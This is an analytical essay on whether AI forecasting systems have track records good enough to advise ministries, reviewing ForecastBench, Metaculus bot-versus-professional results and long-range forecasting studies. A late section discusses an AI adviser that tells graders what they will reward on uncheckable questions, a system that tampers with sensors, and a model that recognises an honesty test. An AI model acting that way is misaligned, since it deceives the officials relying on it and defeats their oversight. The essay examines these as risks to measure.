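Researchers can measure the effects of some policies by running a randomised trial, in which they choose by lot who gets the policy and who does not. No participant experiences both options, but the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their outcomes is a fair estimate of the policy's average effect.

Trials like these have given AI systems an early track record in causal forecasting. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economic studies and asked what effects the researchers would find. The results came out after each model's training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.8 points on an IQ test with a standard deviation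 of 15. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83% of the time.

Advice can be scored, at least where someone runs the trial. The 862 questions provide less evidence than 862 independent ones would, because questions from the same paper are related. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. But these forecasts concern the effects of interventions, so they are more relevant to a minister than a record of election forecasts.

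Sometimes circumstances create a comparison without a trial. Two of the studies Vivalt collected, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with American food aid, compared changes where the rule applied with changes where it did not. International politics has a few such natural experiments. A researcher could compare countries whose leaders narrowly survived an assassination attempt with countries whose leaders were killed in one, because chance largely decides which happens. Such comparisons are harder to find for decisions like signing an alliance, which chance rarely determines.

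Governments also make some decisions hundreds of times a year, such as whether to grant an export licence. A ministry could test an AI adviser on these decisions without choosing any policy at random. It could show officials the AI's advice in only a randomly selected half of the cases, then compare outcomes in the two halves. It would need about 384 cases in each half to detect a rise in good outcomes from 50% to 60%. The test would score the adviser as a whole, although nobody would know what the other choice would have led to in any single case.

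None of these methods works for the decisions on which ministers most want advice. No government would decide at random whether to go to war, and there have been too few nuclear crises to divide into groups. A country could in principle offer a defence treaty to a randomly chosen half of the countries friendly to it. But the other half would notice and might arm themselves or turn to a rival, so they would no longer show what happens when nobody gets a treaty.

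## What have AI forecasters shown on world events so far?

Plain forecasts are much easier to score than advice, and AI systems have made hundreds of thousands of them about real events. Most of the public ones come from ForecastBench and from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. A program creates half of the questions by filling in templates based on data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in the 30 days before a certain date, or whether a swimmer will still hold her world record next month. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Bastani and colleagues give examples from September 2025, including whether fighting between India and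 Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and the end of September, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

Systems that join at different times answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those that got easier ones. For market questions, the researchers therefore subtract the Brier score of the market's own price. Suppose the market price implies a probability of 80%, a model forecasts 90%, and the event happens. The model scores 0.01 and the market 0.04, so the model's adjusted score is −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the model beat the market. For data-series questions, the researchers estimate difficulty from how well all the forecasters did.

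They then add back the average difficulty of the whole pool and convert the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The index gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for answering 50% every time. The average difficulty of the questions changes as more of them resolve, so comparing scores from different dates can be misleading. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed.

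Entrants on the main leaderboard may use any tools. The system from the company Cassi AI breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and gets forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. New systems are added to this leaderboard after 50 days, because rankings change too much before then.

### Level with the superforecasters

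In October 2025, superforecasters still had a better adjusted Brier score (0.081) than the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (0.101). Bastani and colleagues fitted a line to the models' past scores and projected that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

AI forecasters seem to have caught up with superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

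None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a p-value can also be high because there are too few questions to detect a gap, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Harford (2026) gives later overall scores in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. The top two scores correspond to a Brier score of about 0.10, and the score for ordinary people to about 0.14. On market questions alone, Cassi's system led the superforecasters 76.6 to 75.6 in August.

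### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters in this comparison are 39 people who gave their forecasts on 21 July 2024. Today's AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. GPT-4.5, for example, came out seven months later, so the researchers could compare it with the superforecasters only indirectly, through older models. The institute concedes that such extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

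Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. In an earlier post, Good Judgment said an average of about eight forecasters answered each question, half the number on even its most basic commissions. These conditions would make people look worse at forecasting than they are. Developers have also had two years to study the data-series templates, which were new to the superforecasters. Good Judgment has a stake in the result, but the institute's own caveats include some of the same points.

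The obvious answer is to ask the superforecasters again. The institute promised a new round for autumn 2026, and Harford mentions it was gathering more human forecasts. No results had appeared by early December.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids most of these problems, because professionals and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, including the American petrol price in April and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus picked ten professionals for their records on the site, and they answered 99 of these questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, but the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other 198 questions.

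For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The bots' average score against professional forecasters was about −20 in the second quarter of 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was −1.25, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). If the professionals gave a 60% chance to an event that then happened, the bots would score about −20 for saying 49% and −1.25 for saying 59.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 average runs from −4.87 to 2.37, which in the same example corresponds to bot forecasts between about 57% and 61%. This is better evidence of near-equality than ForecastBench's p-values, because the interval also rules out a large average gap in either direction.

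The next season was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26, far too small to distinguish from zero. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals led in every season "by a large margin", but that was before the spring results came out in September.

A single AI system forecasts a little worse than the bot team. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.51, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the summer, four professionals did. Adding bots beyond about ten does not help the team, because the extra ones are worse. All 274 of the summer's bots together scored −12.08.

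Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won it for the first time in the summer of 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, before the Cup ended, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. He still regards the Cups as "exhibition results", and the winner of any large contest has usually had some luck. The team comparison is stronger evidence, even though the professionals narrowly won it.

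### Beating the price

On ForecastBench's market questions, a forecaster can copy the price it is shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Bastani and colleagues think this copying is why GPT-4.5 outscored several newer models.

Dominus's analysis of 527 forecasters found that 442 did worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. It also shows how much access to the price improves forecasts. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

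Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market price. Tested alone, each has a low p-value (0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for doing best on this same leaderboard. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

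A market price is a much harder standard to beat than the simple baselines that hurricane forecasters use, because it combines the judgments of many people with money at stake. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

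For most strategic questions, however, there is no busy market to combine with or copy, so a ministry would need to know how well the AI does without market prices. The basic models' 51.5 is discouraging, but those models could not search for news either. More advanced systems can search, and they find prices when they do. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI forecaster on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found it about as accurate as the market. The AI's explanation of one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A better test for a ministry would let the system search for news but block every market and forecasting site.

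Human forecasters can sometimes do better than market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. With Alaska still undecided, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat wins there, and 0.108 to 0.130 if she loses (lower is better). If she wins, about three-quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did. Their advantage in those three races may come from one good guess about the national mood.

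### Records that outlive their models

A person who forecasts well this year will probably forecast well next year, as the superforecasters did when researchers tested them again. But AI companies replace their models within months, so by the time a model has a track record, its users may have moved on to another.

Among developers who answered a survey about their bots in Metaculus's spring season, nine of the ten highest-placed had used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The season closed in April 2026, and Metaculus published its analysis in September. Vivalt's study of economic trials, from the same year, already used a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Developers could also change models mid-season, so one bot's score may reflect two or three models.

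A new language model's training data may include the outcomes of past events, so the safest test is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results. On ForecastBench that takes at least 50 days, which leaves about four months of use for a model that is in use for six months. If the questions take a year to resolve, that model will be out of use before the results are known.

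A developer who replaces a model can keep some things, including the research procedure around it. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that these procedures made a much larger difference than the choice of model, since nearly everyone was using a leading one. The procedures have also become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot with a simple search and a single set of instructions came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173.

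The general trend towards better models is another reason to trust a successor. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5 two years later. But the trend is a poor guide to the next version. Metaculus gave two neighbouring OpenAI models the same instructions and the same news search, at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | High effort | Standard effort |
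|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

Higher scores are better. The older model did better at high effort and the newer one at standard effort, but the margins of error overlap in both columns. Nearly 300 questions were too few to show which version forecasts better. More effort improved the scores of all eight models that Metaculus tested this way, so a ministry that switched to a newer model but ran it at lower effort to save money could get worse forecasts.

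A newer model may be better on average but worse at the kind of question a minister asks. In the epidemic simulations that Merrill, Lee and Karger ran, more capable models made larger errors when growth was exponential.

One precaution is to run the old and new systems side by side on the same open questions, as ECMWF does with its physics and AI models. Another is to keep the old system, though this means missing later improvements. The company Lightning Rod advertises that customers can run its small forecasting model privately and on a single processor, which should let them keep a version whose record they know. Customers can't do this with a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

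A ministry might instead rely on the developer's record. People trust the Hurricane Center's forecasts even though its staff and models change, partly because it publishes its errors every year. If an AI company's first six forecasting systems had all done well in public tests, that would be some reason to expect the seventh to do well. But six outcomes is a short record, and the company might have changed its training methods since the sixth.

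### Which questions have resolved

By August 2026, more than 3,000 of ForecastBench's market questions had resolved, along with many from data series. They include questions about elections, riots and casualties in border fighting, which matter to foreign ministries. These events happen often enough to count, and their outcomes are usually clear enough to resolve the questions. Premise 3 of the argument, that strategic outcomes are rare, slow and disputed, is therefore too broad, and it is no longer plausible that forecasters can't build any track record in geopolitics.

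Human forecasters have a far larger record than AI forecasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically off in some of the most consequential areas, so a ministry would want separate figures for the subjects it deals with. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) could eventually supply some such figures for AI forecasters. It presents forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, so anyone can compare them as the questions resolve.

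But many of the resolved questions were easy. ForecastBench's question about India and Pakistan was in a round dated 28 September 2025 and closed two days later, by which time most of any casualties it asked about would already have happened. In about half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Good Judgment complains that some supposed tests of judgment are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Alur and colleagues make a similar complaint about questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. Metaculus has a broader mix, but the spring questions had all resolved by May.

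AI forecasters' results on ordinary questions are also weak evidence of how well they forecast conditional and causal questions, or AI itself. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The results also don't show whether AI forecasters can choose useful questions, because someone else chose them. Good Judgment reports that when it asked AI models to write questions on complex topics, they assumed data that did not exist and missed the political context that would make an answer useful.

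ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, so the longest-range questions from July 2024 will not resolve until 2034. Of the 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set that month, 57 had resolved two years later.

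## Does accuracy on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones?

A minister planning policy for the 2040s can check an AI system's accuracy only on forecasts made a few weeks or months ahead, because the longest-range questions are still open. How much she can conclude from that depends on whether the same skill works over decades.

Sometimes it does, because a long-range forecast can be a short-range one repeated. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and the risk never changes, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

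1 − 0.99ᵀ,

which is 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people often take shortcuts here. Some add up the yearly risks and get 100% for the century, while others average them and stay at 1%. A forecaster who knows the yearly risk and does the sum properly will get the long-range risk right too. But errors also build up. Someone who says 2% a year instead of 1% is wrong by one percentage point about next year and by 17 points about the next 25 years. The yearly risk may also change, and then the formula no longer applies.

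### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of political forecasts over decades. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they added 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. They picked slow-changing subjects with known causes to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and they left out easy cases such as Iceland.

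People counted as experts if they had studied or written about the subject professionally. There were four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine experts on borders. The Brier scores below are averages over all three periods, and lower is better.

| Subject | Changed within 25 years | Experts | Non-experts | Added error per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
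| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

The experts were clearly better than the non-experts at forecasting nuclear status. Both groups were well calibrated, but the experts were better at telling which countries would change (their discrimination was 0.046, against 0.023 for the non-experts). The non-experts did slightly better on borders, but the difference could easily be chance. Both groups' border forecasts still beat a formula that gave every case the same probability, set to the actual rate of border changes, which was known only afterwards.

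In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, the nuclear experts comfortably beat both that kind of formula and the assumption that nothing would change. These results are evidence against the view that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead.

Error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear status, though some of that growth occurred because the events became more likely over longer periods. Only one of the 42 nuclear forecasts came true within five years, compared with five within 25. Someone who always gave the correct base rate would have had an error of 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25, an increase of about 0.004 a year. The forecasters' error grew by only 0.002 a year, so they held up well relative to the growing difficulty of the questions. Borders changed more often than nuclear status, which would have made error grow faster there even for equally skilled forecasters.

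The study is much weaker evidence about whether short-range skill carries over. The five nuclear changes come from three countries, some of which appeared in both rounds. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecast periods also overlap. Pakistan's tests counted as a success for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who foresaw them scored well at every range. In that round, only North Korea's change came after the first five years. In the 1988 round, nothing on the list changed within five years. Nobody could have identified the best five-year forecasters and then checked whether they also foresaw later changes.

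The answers were also crude, because forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. Someone who thought the risk was 4% had to write zero, and about 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these faults, and they also checked how much the result depended on how events turned out. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

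Tetlock and colleagues observe that accuracy fell faster on the subject where experts had no short-range advantage. This suggests relying on advisers at long range only where they do better than others at short range, but two subjects are too few to establish such a rule.

### A tournament with answers due in 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a larger attempt to connect short-range and long-range judgment, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about threats to humanity by 2100, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved.

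Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38 questions, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that kept moving as before. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend formula.

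The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the various long-range risks were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views deserved more weight. If the most accurate quarter of the participants had given much higher risks for 2100, for example, that would have been a reason to take high estimates more seriously.

This leaves open whether short-range skill helps at long range, because nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right. People can be good at forecasting 2100 and still disagree about it. The 38 questions may also have measured skill too roughly. Suppose the participants' rankings on these questions and on a second set of 38 had a correlation of only 0.3. Then a true correlation of 0.5 between skill and belief would show up as about 0.27, which is detectable with 169 people. A true correlation of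 0.2 would show up as 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero with that many people. The tournament makes a strong link between skill and belief unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

A ministry that chose the advisers with the best records could still find that they disagree about the long-range risk as much as everyone else does.

### Forecasting AI

Sometimes a good record on other subjects points to the wrong adviser. The tournament asked about scores on three tests of language models and about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

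| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same burst of progress produced all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

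The same thing happened with later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

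The largest surprise was in mathematics. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved one in September by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

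Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so one such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting. But nearly all the misses have been in the same direction, year after year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", though he says some experts see no problem to explain.

The subject explains these failures better than distance in time does, because most of the forecasts looked no more than three years ahead. Superforecasters learn to expect less change than the headlines suggest. That works on most questions, as the success of the no-change formula in the tournament shows, but it probably hurt them on AI. Todd describes something similar in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

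Todd had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025, because results on AI come out every few weeks. Someone forecasting the 2040s could make the same mistake and have no results to correct it with.

People who forecast AI well have had the opposite trouble when they turned to politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not, such as a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. A later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2027*, has been roughly right on technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Two scenarios are a small sample, but they show why a ministry should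 ask which subject a forecasting record comes from as well as how far ahead the forecasts were.

### Growth that stops

Forecasters underestimated AI because they expected a trend to slow down and it didn't. Language models can make the opposite mistake, which Merrill and colleagues found in games of Freeciv as well as in their simulated epidemics. They had 28 models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, territory and population at seven later points in a game. The models gave five numbers for each quantity, ranging from one they estimated the true value had a 10% chance of falling below to one it had a 90% chance of falling below.

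More capable models tended to forecast better at the shortest range but worse at the longest. The correlation between general capability and accuracy fell from 0.67 to −0.42. A ministry that chose its adviser on short-range results would therefore tend to get worse long-range forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues trace this to the high end of the forecasts. The more capable models raised their upper estimates to match a civilisation's fast growth, but then a war or a collapse ended the growth. On American measles cases from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, more capable models did better at two weeks but worse from about 12 weeks on. They also did worse at forecasting house prices three years ahead from figures up to December 2005. There was no such reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

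Identifying the danger did not always improve the forecast. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation. It still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The problem did not appear when Merrill and colleagues asked the models a yes-or-no question about whether a treasury would be larger than before. More capable models did better on it, even at long range. A forecast that is too high by a factor of two and one too high by a factor of a million both count as "yes", so ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions would not reveal this weakness.

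The result may not hold in general. In November 2026 Lee and colleagues, a team that includes Merrill and Karger, published a new version of ForecastBench-Sim. They ran each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same starting point, so they could compare a forecast with the range of possible outcomes instead of just one. This time, more capable models did better at every distance, and the models' upper estimates were too low instead of too high. At 150 turns ahead, models gave outcomes at most a 25% chance of passing a given level, but 56% of outcomes passed it. On the measles data the figure was 82%.

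The two findings on measles could both be true if most forecasts were too low and a few were so high that they ruined the stronger models' averages. The new game results are better evidence than the old ones because they depend less on luck. But Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings available, and in the earlier study the reversal was stronger when models reasoned for longer. Whether capability helps or hurts at long range seems to depend on details that nobody has identified.

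In both versions, the models had serious trouble at long range. In the new Freeciv tests, none of the 24 models forecast quantities as well as a formula that added the average change seen in other games to the current value. The best model's error was almost six times the formula's. The formula had an unfair advantage because it used games the models had not seen, but a ministry with good historical data would have a similar advantage.

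Lee and colleagues also tested rare events, which matter more for strategy. They used Micropolis, a version of the city-building game *SimCity* with occasional fires, floods and other disasters. On events with a chance between 5 and 95%, 23 of the 24 models did better than saying 50% every time. On rarer events, whose true chance averaged 1.5%, every model guessed too high, with average estimates ranging from 5 to 30% across models. More capable models overestimated less. Still, a system could have a good record on ordinary questions and greatly overestimate the risk of wars.

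### When the adviser disagrees with the experts

An adviser who always agrees with the experts is easy to believe but adds little. If a machine gives better strategic advice than any human, the benefit comes when it disagrees with the experts, which is also when people have the least reason to believe it.

Some researchers doubt that AI will ever depart from expert opinion and be right often enough to matter. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and people are already near that limit. So far AI has only matched the best humans, as Wilson found on Metaculus. But *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that some long-range questions, unlike sports matches, may depend very little on chance.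 One might be whether cheap AI labour will replace human workers or make them more productive. A mind that really understood economics could perhaps work out the answer even while human experts still disagreed.

Suppose such a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, experts are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, and the machine will be right in 69% of those disagreements. A minister who always sided with the machine when they disagreed would do well on average, but would still be wrong in nearly a third of those cases.

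If the machine's accuracy on long-range questions instead fell to 70% and the experts' fell only to 75%, the machine would be right in just 44% of disagreements. The minister should then side with the experts, even though the machine's short-range record would be the same as in the previous case.

Agreement with the experts would not help her tell the cases apart. When two advisers who make independent mistakes agree, their answer is more likely to be right, but that doesn't show which of them to follow when they disagree. A language model trained on everything the experts wrote will also share some of their mistakes.

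*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives examples of both situations. In it, Alexander asked two companies' AI forecasters whether the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040, and they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on the wording, and Alexander was pleased with the match. The match is mild evidence that the AI forecasters are as good as she is, but it could not have shown that they were better.

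Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One system's forecast was 1% and the other's was 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into securing such a treaty. He decided that the question was unlike those the systems are good at, and pointed out that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on the future of AI before. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he predicts in the same essay that other people will be too stubborn to believe AI forecasters.

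His reason is fair, given how badly good forecasters have done on AI. But anyone could use it against almost any unwelcome strategic forecast, because important strategic questions are nearly always unusual in some way. A minister can object that a particular war, alliance or technology has no precedent, and she will often be right. Outcomes won't settle the matter either. If nobody signs the treaty, that result favours a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

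Alexander could also have believed the forecast and kept working for the treaty. A 1% chance of a very good outcome may be worth a lot of money, but he needed to know how much his movement's efforts would raise that chance. That is a causal forecast, and a record of ordinary forecasts is a poor guide to it. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another set of tests built on Freeciv, found that eleven language models' rankings at ordinary forecasting did not consistently match their rankings at predicting the effects of interventions. Ordinary forecasting was also not enough to identify useful advice when AI agents played the game.

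### Questions that nobody can check

A model might also have learned the answer to a long-range question but not output it. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, has described why this would be hard to notice. According to *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, he uses "inaccessible information" for things that a model may learn accurately because they help it make predictions, but that people cannot easily extract from it. For example, a model that predicts the positions of planets might have learned the laws of gravity, but there might be no simple way to reward it for describing them honestly.

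An AI adviser to a foreign ministry could be in the same position. Suppose its developers train it partly on questions whose answers they can check, such as how a rival will vote at the United Nations next week, and partly on questions they cannot check, such as whether the rival's leader means to keep a treaty. They can reward accuracy on the voting questions, but on the treaty questions they can only reward answers that sound plausible and fit with everything else the adviser has told them.

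The adviser could then earn full marks either by always giving its real estimate or by working out which answer the developers will reward and giving that. Both methods produce the same forecasts on questions about votes, where the rewarded answer is the true one, and their forecasts differ only on questions that nobody can check.

Checking more outcomes does not help to distinguish the two ways of answering, because each correct forecast about a vote is equally likely under both. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 to 1 however many outcomes are checked. If the adviser were only less accurate at long range, a ministry could allow for that by treating its numbers with more caution. But an adviser that answers to please would err towards what the minister hopes to hear, which is harder to allow for.

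*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more dramatic version. An imagined system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and searches for actions that lead to good-looking results. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The system's predictions of the images would be correct, and its model of the world might include the tampering, but anyone judging the plan by the images would approve it.

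A twenty-year forecast is harder to check than the vote but easier to check than the leader's intentions. People will be able to check it in 2046, which is too late for developers training a system in 2026. If they grade such forecasts now, they are grading how convincing the reasoning sounds.

A forecaster's record cannot rule out this kind of dishonesty, but that does not mean it is likely. Reporting an estimate takes less work than forming one and then deciding what to say instead, so training might produce honest answers by default. Developers who reward a forecaster only for outcomes, and not for approval, also give it less reason to please people. But the language models inside today's forecasters were usually also trained on people's ratings of their answers.

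### Measuring how far skill carries over

Some skill very probably carries over. Someone who looks up base rates, breaks a question into parts and notices what would change her mind can do the same whether the question is about next month or 2046. Factual knowledge carries over too. The nuclear experts of 1997 presumably knew which countries had weapons programmes and why, and that knowledge stayed useful for years.

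Models that do well on one forecasting test also tend to do well on others, but this may reflect their general capability. Model rankings in Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard and 0.86 with that of Prophet Arena, which scores forecasts on live market questions, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. The models ranged from fairly weak to very strong, and strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything. After an adjustment for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three margins of error included zero. A ministry choosing between two leading systems would learn little from these results about which was better at long range.

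The ministry could learn more by asking the same system about the same subject over several time ranges, perhaps a month, a year and five years, and comparing each forecast with a simple baseline, as the Hurricane Center does for storms. To avoid the overlap in Tetlock and colleagues' study, the ministry would score the five-year forecasts only on what happened after the first year. It could then extrapolate the trend in accuracy to slightly longer ranges, as long as the same causes seemed to be at work.

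The tournament's next results should help, because more of its questions resolve in 2030 and the organisers plan to check whether people who were accurate by 2025 are also accurate over five to eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%.

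Disagreements with experts need a separate score. A ministry could record its experts' forecasts alongside the machine's and score only the questions where the two differ. If the machine is right in 69% of disagreements, as in the first example above, the ministry would need about 53 independent disagreements to show that the machine does better than a coin toss. If the experts and the machine disagree on one question in four, that means roughly 200 questions. The ministry could easily collect that many short-range questions in a few months. Repeating the exercise with one-year questions would show whether the machine's advantage shrinks at longer range.

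Honesty is harder to measure. Testers could ask questions that the machine believes nobody can check but whose answers they secretly know, such as what a rival government decided at a meeting whose minutes they hold. If the machine was accurate on openly checkable questions but its answers to these leaned towards what the ministry hoped was true, the ministry would know not to rely on its twenty-year forecasts. Passing the test would be weaker evidence of honesty, because a machine more capable than its testers might recognise the test.

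## Why have governments made little use of forecasts shown to be accurate?

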